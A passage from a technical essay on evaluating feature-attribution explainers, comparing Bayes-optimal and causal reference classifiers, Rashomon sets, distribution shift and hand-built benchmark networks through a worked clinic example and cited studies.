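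A trained network does have an output for impossible inputs, and its designer can exploit this. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional values. Frye and colleagues argue that the new network has the same bias as the old one, because it can infer sex from other features. Anyone building a benchmark that compares an explainer's scores with those of "the optimal predictor" would have to specify which of two such networks they meant.

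*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) illustrates the problem with a function of two features on data that form a ring. The function clearly depends on the first feature, but its outputs off the ring are chosen so that the feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. The paper proposes shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values, so that the average covers every combination of feature values. It proves that a feature with zero importance on this larger set can be dropped without changing the function there.

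This is useful for examining a trained model, but it makes the Bayes classifier a worse reference. If we shuffle the clinic's two records independently, they differ in half of the rows, and the Bayes classifier is undefined on those rows.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes ManifoldShap, a compromise that aims to avoid impossible inputs without giving credit to features the model doesn't use. It draws absent features as the interventional form does, but discards any combination outside a chosen region, such as the region where data occur. In the clinic, it discards every patient whose records disagree. All four rules then get the same values, with 0 for C and 0.25 for each record. The conditional form also gives the four rules matching values, but C gets 0.067. Avoiding impossible inputs therefore makes the explanations of the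 optimal rules agree, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the features.

### How far near-optimal models differ in practice

Real models are rarely exactly optimal, so researchers study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) traces a common definition to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who in 2019 also proposed measuring how much a feature's importance varies across the set. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a 2020 follow-up in which Dong and Rudin plotted each feature's importance in many such models as a "cloud".

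In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured the variation in neural networks. For each setting, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data, the units randomly switched off during training, or all three. They then used four explainers to compare the most important features for pairs of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for the same input.

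Explanations of the networks often differed on which features mattered most. On the three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally caused the largest differences. On the two image datasets, the sources of randomness made less difference, and tightening the accuracy tolerance from 3 percentage points to 0.1 hardly changed the overlap between explanations. So including less accurate models does not fully account for the differences between explanations on the image datasets. But the study used small networks, and its measure of overlap combines real differences between networks with the explainers' errors.

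Apicella and colleagues cite an earlier finding that explanations within a Rashomon set become more consistent as the training data grow. We would expect this if some of the disagreement came from networks that had not yet learned the posterior. But more data would not help to choose between E and E′.

A simulation from Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, shows why the two causes need separating. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model, all with low error. The average size of the SHAP values differed between the models, and two of the five reversed the order of the last two features. This seems to be ordinary learning error, though Li attributes it to underspecification, meaning that the data can't determine which model is right. The features vary independently over their full ranges,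 so there are no copies or impossible combinations, and with enough data only the true formula minimizes squared error. The two features that changed places also have nearly equal true importance, 24 and 25.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) used formal verification to confirm that several decision-making policies behaved identically in their original environment, and found that their feature attributions still differed. The policies also behaved differently when the environment changed, so the attributions may have reflected real differences between the policies that did not affect their behavior in the original environment.

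Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They define three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- It is complete if it never leaves two features tied.

No ranking can have all three if the class contains two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. In the clinic, ranking E above E′ is wrong for the model that outputs E′, and the reverse is wrong for the model that outputs E. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so its practical importance depends on how often such pairs of models arise.

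Caraker and colleagues show that attributions are unstable whenever two features are interchangeable in the data and the model class treats them symmetrically. Swapping the two features inside a model leaves its loss unchanged but swaps their attributions. They found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. On one breast cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of two correlated features 48% of the time.

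The type of model affects how unequal the credit is. Random forests tend to share credit almost equally between interchangeable features, because each tree trains independently. Boosted trees train in sequence, so choosing one feature early can reduce later use of the other. Caraker and colleagues derive that the ratio of the two features' importance in boosted trees is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this predicts a ratio of 5.26, far above the 1.30 they measured for trees of depth 3 and the 1.90 for depth 6.

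They also say that Lasso, a linear method that penalizes the total size of the weights, keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. But when one feature is an exact copy of another, the penalty is the same however we split a positive weight between them, so the split depends on the fitting algorithm. A penalty on the squared weights would select the equal split.

The proposed solution, DASH, averages the importance scores of many retrained models. If half of the models use E and half use E′, DASH gives E and E′ equal importance. This is a stable description of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it would mislead someone examining a deployed model that uses only E.

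### What a full specification settles

We can still define an optimum by stating the distribution, the loss, the features and the model class. The lowest achievable loss is then a definite number, and we can ask which models reach it. If any function is allowed and the loss is squared error or log loss, every model that reaches it matches the posterior on practically every input that can occur.

Squared error often gives a unique answer for a restricted class too. For any two models f and g, their average satisfies

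E[(Y − (f + g)/2)²] = ½E[(Y − f)²] + ½E[(Y − g)²] − ¼E[(f − g)²]

If f and g were both optimal but gave different outputs on the data, the last term would make their average better than either. This is impossible if the class contains the average. Linear models therefore have a single best function on the data, though many sets of weights produce it when features are duplicated. The argument doesn't apply to neural networks of a fixed size, because the average of two may need a larger network.

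The equation also limits how much near-optimal models can differ. If the class contains the average of any two of its models, then two models within ε of the lowest squared error have a mean squared difference of at most 4ε. But even when ε is small, these models can use the features differently. In the running example, a model that ignores C is within 0.01 of the lowest squared error.

Frye and colleagues show that if the model is the posterior, the conditional form of v(S) is the probability of the label given the features in S. In the running example, the probability of infection is 0.5 with no features known, 0.75 given C = 1, 0.9 given E = 1 and 0.964 given both. The conditional Shapley values are then 0.157 for C and 0.307 for E. Anyone who knows the distribution can compute them without a trained model or any assumption about impossible inputs.

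They checked this on survey data about drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and divided the resulting gains in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the conditional values for a single forest trained on all ten features, averaged over the data.

### What remains undetermined

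More than one decision rule can be optimal for a given loss. If a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss, the decision threshold is 0.75, which is also the posterior when C = 0 and E = 1. The rules "E" and "C and E" then have the same expected cost, 0.2 if a miss costs 1. But "E" ignores C, while "C and E" gives C half the credit at C = 1, E = 1. Such ties are rare, but the two rules are almost equally good when the cost ratio is close to three.

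Even a unique posterior can be explained either as a probability or as log-odds. When C = 1 and E = 1, the interventional form gives 23% of the credit for the probability to C, but a third of the credit for the log-odds. The two scales contain the same information, so no loss or dataset can determine which one to explain.

A single function can also have more than one attribution. Shapley values are the only division of credit that satisfies a certain list of axioms, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that many versions exist in practice, because the axioms apply only after someone has chosen the payoff for each set of features. Other explainers require similar choices, such as the starting point in Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey apply this method to the product of two features at the input (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), each feature gets half the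 credit. Starting from (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only that feature changes. On inputs of 0 and 1, this product is the rule "C and E", which is optimal for the clinic that fears false alarms. That clinic could specify its costs, features and patients completely and still get either answer, depending on whether it compares an exposed patient who tested positive with an unexposed or an exposed patient who tested negative.

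## What each reference says when the data distribution changes

A clinic's costs, features and patients determine its Bayes classifier, which can change if the clinic sees more exposed patients, a new variant of the virus arrives, or the supplier sends a bad batch of tests. These changes affect the Bayes and causal references differently, so an explainer can pass a benchmark one year and fail it the next, even if neither the explainer nor the model has changed.

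### Where the data can change

In the running example, the probability of any combination of values is a product of three parts:

P(C, Y, E) = P(C) × P(Y | C) × P(E | Y)

The data distribution has three parts: how common exposure is, how exposure leads to infection, and how the test responds to infection. The causal classifier depends only on how exposure leads to infection. The Bayes posterior depends on that and on how the test responds to infection.

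| What changes | Example | Causal reference | Bayes posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes, P(C) | more patients are exposed | same | same |
| The label's mechanism, P(Y given C) | a new variant | changes | changes |
| The effects, P(E given Y) | a worse test | same | changes |

Suppose the new variant is so infectious, and infection without exposure so rare, that Y matches C 95% of the time. The log-odds weight of C rises from 1.10 to 2.94, above E's 2.20, so the Bayes classifier switches from E to C. The two references then agree on every decision.

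*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes similar changes in medicine. A new definition of sepsis replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, which changed the label. In the paper's lung cancer example, wider screening would find patients earlier, when they have lost less weight, so this effect of the disease would change while the causes stayed the same.

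Machine learning researchers usually classify shifts without a causal graph. They call it covariate shift when the distribution of the features changes but the probability of the label given the features does not, and concept shift when that probability changes. Butler and colleagues object that one statistical pattern can have several causes that need different remedies. This ambiguity also affects the choice of reference, because a new variant and a bad batch of tests both change P(Y | C, E), but only the variant changes the causal reference.

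Another type, label shift, changes how common each label is but not the distribution of features given the label. Suppose that infection causes both C and E, as in one version of the example, and that the share of infected patients falls from half to 5%. The prior odds of infection fall to 1 to 19. A positive E alone no longer makes infection more likely than not, but when C and E are both 1, the odds are 27 to 19. The Bayes classifier therefore changes from "E" to "C and E", and the interventional credit for C at C = 1, E = 1 rises from 0 to 0.40. The causal classifier still uses neither feature.

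### A worse test

If E matches Y with probability q, the log-odds weight of E is ln(q/(1 − q)), and nothing else changes.

| q | Accuracy of old Bayes rule (E) | Accuracy of causal classifier (C) | New Bayes classifier | Its accuracy | Log-odds weight of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | E | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | C | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1 − E | 0.9 | −2.20 |

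At q = 0.1 the test is usually wrong, so the best rule predicts the opposite of its result. For any q between 0.25 and 0.75, C is the better predictor.

Suppose that the clinic trained its model when q was 0.9 and still uses it. The model outputs E. At C = 1, E = 1, a correct explainer gives E a credit of 0.5 and C nothing, which matches the Bayes classifier at q = 0.9. At q = 0.6, the new Bayes classifier gives C 0.5 and E nothing, so the same explanation of the same model is now completely wrong by this standard. At q = 0.1, the reference gives E −0.5. The explainer again passes a benchmark that compares only the size of the scores, but it fails one that also checks their sign.

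A broken explainer that credits C for every model would fail at q = 0.9 and pass at q = 0.6. Results under the causal reference are at least stable, since the correct explainer fails and the broken one passes at every q.

The change is more gradual if the reference is the posterior instead of the classifier. At q = 0.6, E still provides 27% of the log-odds when both features are 1. But the old posterior is badly overconfident in the test. Its squared error rises from 0.080 to 0.272, compared with 0.188 for the causal reference and 0.182 for the new posterior.

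The effect of changing q also depends on the form of Shapley value. For the model that outputs E, the interventional values at C = 1, E = 1 are the same at every q, because half of all patients still test positive. The conditional values depend on how C and E vary together, so C receives a credit of 0.1 at q = 0.9, 0.025 at q = 0.6 and −0.1 at q = 0.1, although the model never uses C.

### Background data

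A change in the distribution of the causes doesn't change either reference function, but it can change their Shapley values, because interventional Shapley values compare a patient with a background dataset, usually a sample of other patients. For the posterior's log-odds, the Shapley value of C is its contribution for this patient minus its average contribution in the background.

When half of the patients are exposed, the average is 0 and an exposed patient's C gets 1.10. When 90% are exposed, the average is 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.88, so C gets only 0.22. More patients now test positive as well, 66% instead of 50%, which lowers the credit for a positive test:

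| Share exposed | C, exposed patient | C, unexposed patient | E, positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | −1.10 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 0.22 | −1.98 | 1.49 |

For an unexposed patient with a positive test, the feature with the larger absolute Shapley value changes from E to C. The patient's posterior is still 0.75, but being unexposed is now unusual, and Shapley values measure how a patient differs from the background.

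The causal reference is no more stable in this respect. When C = 1, C's credit in the causal classifier's decision falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If a benchmark computes its reference scores from the old patients and the explainer uses the new ones, the two sets of scores will differ even when both calculations are correct. Using the same background data for both removes this discrepancy. Comparing log-odds weights also avoids it, because the log-odds gap between an exposed and an unexposed patient is 2.20 in both rows.

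Some researchers use this sensitivity to monitor models. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, defines explanation shift as a difference between the explanations of predictions on training data and on new data. Measuring it needs no labels, which often arrive long after the predictions. But explanation shift is misleading for the model that outputs E, with the old patients as the background. When exposure becomes more common, the attributions change because more patients test positive, yet the model is still right 90% of the time. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the attributions have the same distribution as before, but the model is now wrong 90% of the time. Attributions can show that the distribution of the features a model uses has changed, but not whether the change has made the model worse. *Feature salience*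 (2026) notes that attribution methods, which usually explain one trained model, are not intended to detect distribution shifts.

### A theorem about small shifts

A theorem by Li seems to imply that every simplified explanation will fail after some small shift. It treats an explanation as a simple model, f_E, and compares it with the true model, f_W. Losses lie between 0 and B, and the average losses of the two models on the original distribution P differ by at most ε₀. There is also a region A where the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least δ. Now let cases from A replace a share λ of the population:

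P̃ = (1 − λ)P + λP(· | A)

The theorem gives a lower bound on the explanation's excess loss in the new population:

L(f_E, P̃) − L(f_W, P̃) ≥ λδ − ε₀

The excess loss is at least −ε₀ in the original part of the population and at least δ in the added part, and averaging the two proves the bound.

Li concludes that a modest shift "leaves the ground-truth model unchanged but exposes the explanation model's hidden error". The inequality is correct, but it does not support such a strong reading. In the running example, suppose the true model is the posterior and the explanation is the simpler model that ignores C and outputs 0.9 or 0.1. Their squared errors are 0.0804 and 0.0900, so ε₀ is 0.0096. The explanation is worst for the 30% of patients whose C and E disagree, where it gives E's value a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75. This increases its squared error for them by δ = (0.9 − 0.75)² =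 0.0225.

The bound is therefore positive only if λ is above 0.0096/0.0225, or about 43%, which is not a modest shift. Even if every patient came from this region, the explanation's error would exceed the true model's by only 0.0225. The true model's error would more than double, from 0.080 to 0.188, because these patients are harder to diagnose. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the change in the true model's loss to at most λB, and λB is never smaller than the excess the theorem guarantees for the explanation.

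The theorem also assumes that the region A exists, but some simplifications have no such region. For example, if we score decisions by counting mistakes, the rule "output E" makes the same decision as the full posterior for every patient.

The bad batch of tests fits the theorem's formula if A can depend on the label. Here A contains the patients whose test is wrong. Replacing a third of the population with these patients lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the old Bayes classifier's error rate from 10% to 40%. That classifier then does worse than a simple explanation that follows C.

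Li's theorem applies to explanations meant to describe a pattern in the data. A statement about the model itself, such as "this model outputs E", remains true however the data distribution changes.

### When a predictor carries over

A causal graph can show in advance which predictors will remain valid when the data distribution shifts. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) adds a node S to the graph, with an arrow from S to every variable whose mechanism changes. The probability of the label Y given a set of features stays the same after the shift if those features d-separate S from Y, meaning they block every path between S and Y.

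A path that runs through a variable, as in S → C → Y, is blocked if that variable is one of the features. A path on which two arrows meet, as in S → E ← Y, works the other way round. It is blocked unless the variable where they meet, or one of its effects, is among the features. In the running example:

- If the causes change, the path is S → C → Y. The features {C} and {C, E} both block it, but {E} does not. When 90% of patients are exposed, P(Y = 1 | E = 1) rises from 0.9 to 0.955.
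- If the test changes, the path is S → E ← Y. The set {C} leaves it blocked, but {C, E} opens it, because a positive result now means something different.
- If the label's mechanism changes, S points straight at Y and no features can block the path.

The condition concerns the posterior, so the decisions may stay the same even when the condition fails. For example, if q falls only to 0.8, the Bayes classifier still follows E.

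When no hidden variable affects more than one of the other variables, the largest set of features that predicts the label in the same way after the distribution changes excludes only those effects of the label whose own mechanisms have changed, and anything downstream of them. This set can include effects of the label whose mechanisms did not change, so the best predictor that uses it may match neither the Bayes reference nor the causal one.

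Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a linear example. Two causes, X₁ and X₂, add up to Y, apart from some noise, and two effects, X₃ and X₄, are noisy copies of Y. Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. In the new setting, X₁, X₂ and X₃ all receive an additional constant t. The table gives the squared error, in the new setting, of predictors from the old one:

| Features used | Squared error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
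|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| X₁, X₂ (all causes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The predictor that uses all four features is best until t reaches about 1.22, and it beats the predictor that uses all the causes until t is about 2.45. The predictor that uses only one cause is worst throughout, since it doesn't account for the change in the other. The new Bayes predictor differs from the old one only in its constant, not its weights. A benchmark that compares gradients would therefore show no change in the reference, even at t = 3, where the old predictor's error has quadrupled.

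The same graphical condition applies when a dataset leaves some people out. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a Bayes-optimal model generalizes from selected records to the whole population if its features d-separate selection from the label. Suppose the clinic keeps the record of every patient who tests positive but only one in ten of the others. The path is now Y → E → S, and E blocks it, so the Bayes reference, which uses the posterior given C and E, is still correct for all patients. The causal reference does not carry over, because C alone does not block the path. In these records, 61% of the unexposed patients are infected, compared with 25% in reality, so a causal classifier computed from them would predict infection for everyone and assign no importance to C.

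The causal reference can also change when a hidden cause becomes more or less common. In the earlier example with an unrecorded gene, no set of recorded features can block the path through the gene. Suppose the share of people with the gene falls from 50% to 20%. The infection rate then falls from 75% to 51% among exposed people and from 25% to 15% among the unexposed, although exposure and the gene have the same effects as before.

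Data from the old setting can't show which features will carry over to the new one. Kostin and colleagues point out that identifying these features requires knowledge of the causal graph and the shift, or some labelled examples from the new setting.

### Sixteen real prediction tasks

In theory, then, the causal reference is safest when everything except the label's mechanism can change a lot. Nastl and Hardt tested whether this advantage appears in ordinary tabular data. They used 16 tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. Each dataset contains several domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. They trained models on some domains and tested them on another.

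They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. A broader set of "arguably causal" features also included plausible causes and features that may both affect the label and be affected by it. The strict sets were small, with 4 of 23 features for predicting income and 5 of 7,491 for predicting length of stay in intensive care. The broader sets often included almost every feature, such as 25 of 28 for predicting who receives food stamps and 39 of 40 for predicting sepsis.

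For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned a range of models, from boosted trees to methods designed to find stable causal relationships. They chose settings by accuracy in the original domains, so the models could not adapt to the new domain. They trained 42,000 models for the main experiments and another 460,000 for the robustness checks.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the original and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the strictly causal features predicted so little that models using only those features essentially gave everyone the most common label.

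Nastl and Hardt also compared the shift gap, which is the accuracy in the new domain minus the accuracy in the original ones. Causal predictors generally did not lose less accuracy in the new domain, which could have been an advantage even if they were less accurate overall. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy than strictly causal ones. The causal features had the better gap only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority label. The gaps for all features and for the arguably causal set were indistinguishable in 15 tasks, which is not surprising because the two sets overlap so much.

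Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the label. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant in the original domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on some of the same tasks. Their average accuracies, in percent, show the size of the differences for boosted trees (XGBoost) and a standard neural network:

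| Model | Features | Original domains | New domain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | causal | 81.24 | 69.92 | 11.32 |
| XGBoost | arguably causal | 84.84 | 76.72 | 8.12 |
| XGBoost | all | 85.22 | 77.00 | 8.22 |
| Neural network | causal | 80.51 | 69.70 | 10.81 |
| Neural network | arguably causal | 81.93 | 73.84 | 8.09 |
| Neural network | all | 83.64 | 73.29 | 10.35 |

The strict causal set is clearly the worst in both cases. But the neural network did slightly better in the new domain with the arguably causal features than with all features. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings for each model instead of tuning it, which may explain why their results differ from Nastl and Hardt's.

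The strict sets differ from the full ones in size as well as in causal status. Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of features for each task to check whether any beat the full set. They did not use them to test whether causal features beat the same number of other features. Almost none of the subsets beat the full set. The exception was in a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested, one of the most obvious causes in the study, improved accuracy in the new domain.

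Algorithms that search for causes automatically did not help much. One of them, PC, found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, though this is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

These results weaken one argument for using the causal reference in explainer benchmarks, that a model must be fragile if it relies on effects of the label. On these tasks, an explainer that credits such features may be describing a model that also works better when the data distribution changes.

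### Why the causal features did worse

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the minimax theorem, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. To explain the success of the full set, they argue that if the domains are "positive reweightings of one another", the Bayes classifier for one is also the Bayes classifier for the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not always if they can also depend on the label. In the running example, every combination of C, Y and E is possible at both q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, yet the two Bayes classifiers are opposites.

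Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposedly causal features were often the unstable ones. They examined three tasks where the full feature set had an especially large advantage. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest concept shifts, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. They inferred that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that hidden variables affected both the features and the label.

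Third, the relationship between one cause and the label can change because another cause has become more common, even if the dataset records both. The predictor that used only X₁ in the linear example failed for this reason.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation with the formula

y = ax + s b·r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features and the noise has variance 1. They trained linear models with s = 1 and tested them with s = 1 and s = −1. The model with all the features won when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x won when s became −1.

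We can work out where the advantage changes hands. If x and r are independent with mean zero and b·r has variance V, the expected squared errors are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V
only x: 1 + s²V

Using only x is better when s is below ½, which means the relationship with r has lost more than half of its strength. This agrees with their point that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of non-causal features. The simulation is an odd test of causal theory, though, because if we read the formula as a structural equation, r is a cause of y, and reversing s changes the label's own mechanism. The simulation shows that reversing a relationship hurts a model that relies on it, but this would also be true of a cause.

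Reddy and colleagues argue that a non-causal feature can help when the distribution of a hidden confounder differs between domains, as in the gene example, because the feature carries information about the confounder. In their simulation, the error in new domains fell when they added features that were caused by the confounder but had no effect on the label.

Their evidence from the real tasks is weaker. They estimate how much information the domain provides about the label once the features are known, and for seven of eight datasets the estimate is around 2. These estimates can't be accurate, because the labels are binary and the true value can't exceed 1 bit. Even accurate estimates would show only that P(Y | X) differs between domains, not that a hidden confounder is responsible. *Feature salience* adds that a confounder can create a stable correlation if both of its effects are natural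 phenomena that do not vary between domains.

Another explanation is that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading datasets for testing models in new domains. In most of them, models that were more accurate in the original domain were also more accurate in the new one. They argue that this pattern should disappear if a shift makes models that rely on spurious correlations less accurate, so most of these datasets can't test for that reliance. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

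Average accuracy can also hide failures on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the overall pattern can arise from mixing different kinds of test examples. In the running example, suppose that 90% of the new patients come from clinics where q is 0.9 and 10% from a clinic where q is 0.1. Following E is right for 82% of the new patients, compared with 75% for C, but it is wrong for 90% of those at the clinic where q is 0.1.

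Some later evidence favors causal information. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new features. On US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when the data changed from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that relied on correlations did worse than the original features in two of the three shifts. But *CAFE* uses the graph as a soft preference and does not restrict its models to the causes of the label, so this result doesn't show that the causal classifier would have done well.

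Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods may help. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals. The other is predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system, which can alter how staff record a patient's condition but not the condition itself.

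## Telling a faulty explainer from a model that differs from the reference

Models often predict best when they use effects of the label as well as its causes, and a correct explanation of such a model will not match the causal reference. A low score against any ideal classifier can therefore arise because the model uses different features from the ideal classifier or because the explainer misreports which features the model uses. The score alone doesn't show which, and a high score doesn't rule out either.

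### Two models and two explainers

Suppose one model outputs C, another outputs E, and we explain both at C = 1, E = 1. A faithful explainer computes the interventional Shapley values exactly. A broken explainer gives C a credit of 0.5 and E none, regardless of the model.

| Model | Explainer | Credit for C | Credit for E | Against the causal reference | Against the Bayes reference | Against the model |
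|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs C | faithful | 0.5 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| Outputs C | always C | 0.5 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| Outputs E | faithful | 0 | 0.5 | wrong | right | right |
| Outputs E | always C | 0.5 | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |

The broken explainer scores perfectly on both models against the causal reference, while the faithful one fails on the model that outputs E. Using the Bayes classifier as the reference does reveal the broken explainer here, but only by luck, because an explainer that always credited E would pass on both models.

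Testing more models doesn't help. If 90 out of 100 models output E, the faithful explainer matches the causal reference for the other 10, while the broken one matches it for all 100.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* finds the same ambiguity in tests that use no ideal classifier. Suppose an explainer attributes a network's "bird" prediction to the bird's body, but the network still predicts "bird" after we delete the body from the photograph. The explainer may be wrong, or the network may respond unreliably to a damaged picture. In user studies, people who try to predict a model's output from an explanation may fail because they don't understand the data.

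*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* concludes from its experiments that benchmarks of this kind mainly measure the model and the explainer as a combined system. That can be useful. A hospital buying a complete system may only want to know whether the highlighted regions match those a radiologist would choose. But the hospital can't tell from the result whether to replace the explainer or the model.

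### The objection from graph networks

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) raises this objection about graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network by passing information along its links. Benchmarks for these models usually treat the links that the designer used to define the label as the correct explanation. Judging an explanation against those links is wrong if the trained model relies on other links.

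In one experiment, the model predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, so the correct explanation is the shortest path between them. If two paths are equally short, a model can make the right prediction from either, and a ground truth that marks only one will count the other as a mistake. Another experiment uses communities of nodes, and a third tests whether explainers can handle negative evidence, meaning evidence against the predicted class.

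Faber and colleagues tested five explainers, including Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer, a method designed for graphs. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), a later benchmark, their models' accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. A model with 0.81 accuracy misclassifies about one node in five, so it can't be following the designer's rule everywhere.

Agarwal and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier tabular benchmarks, where a model may use features that are only correlated with those that determine the label. Such a model can still be accurate. Let the label be 1 when x₁ + x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian features with equal variance, and let x₃ and x₄ be noisy copies of x₁ and x₂, each with a correlation of 0.99 with its original. A model that uses only the sign of x₃ + x₄ is right 95.5% of the time. OpenXAI introduced SynthGauss to address this problem, but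 its theorem, even where it holds, covers only the most accurate model.

### Networks with hand-set weights

One remedy is to build the model by hand, so that its designer knows how it computes every output. *AttributionLab* justifies this by training a network on two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the center and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but was right half the time when shown only the central objects.

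They conclude that the network completely ignored the center. The tests don't quite prove this. A network could add 1 to its score for a round central object and 2 for a round edge object, and predict the second class when the score exceeds 1.5. It would get the same results in all three tests, even though the central object affects its score. The experiment does show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using the central object as the designer intended.

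*AttributionLab* then sets the weights of a larger network by hand. Its task is to find which of several colors covers the most pixels in an image. The basic unit is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. For whole numbers, the following combination is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

above(i, x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

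Subtracting above(N, x) from above(N − 1, x) gives a detector for exactly N. A color detector adds three of these detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values, then subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The resulting network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and every pixel of a target color counts equally. Pixels of the other target colors lower the probability of the color being explained, so the ground truth includes the sign of each pixel's effect.

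The researchers scored explainers by F1, which combines the share of credit that goes to relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that receive credit, and set the pass mark at 0.5. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments. Integrated Gradients passed when its starting point was the true background color, a dark gray, and failed when it was black, a common default.

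Testing an explainer on this network can disprove the claim that it works for every model of this type, but can't prove it. It's also unclear how much the failures matter for trained networks. The color detector ignores a pixel if its red value is off by a single step, while a trained network would probably respond more gradually. The researchers acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

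Lee and colleagues, who built XAI-Units, ran the same explainers on hand-built networks and on networks trained for the same tasks. The table gives some of the mean squared errors, where lower is better:

| Explainer | Task | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | features that cancel each other | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Input × gradient | OR rule | 3.287 | 0.066 |
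| KernelSHAP | AND rule | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| DeepLIFT | features whose zero value matters | 0.000 | 0.351 |

The first three explainers did better on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that canceling features in the hand-built network reduce the gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. On the OR task, the trained network's squared error was only 0.002, so it gave almost the same outputs as the hand-built one on the test data. But two networks can give the same outputs on the inputs that occur and still have very different gradients there, and input × gradient depends on those gradients.

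The error of 0.351 in DeepLIFT's explanations could come from the network, from DeepLIFT or from both. The trained network had an average squared error of 1.1 on that task, so it had learned the rule badly, but the benchmark still compared DeepLIFT's explanations of the network with the correct answers for the rule.

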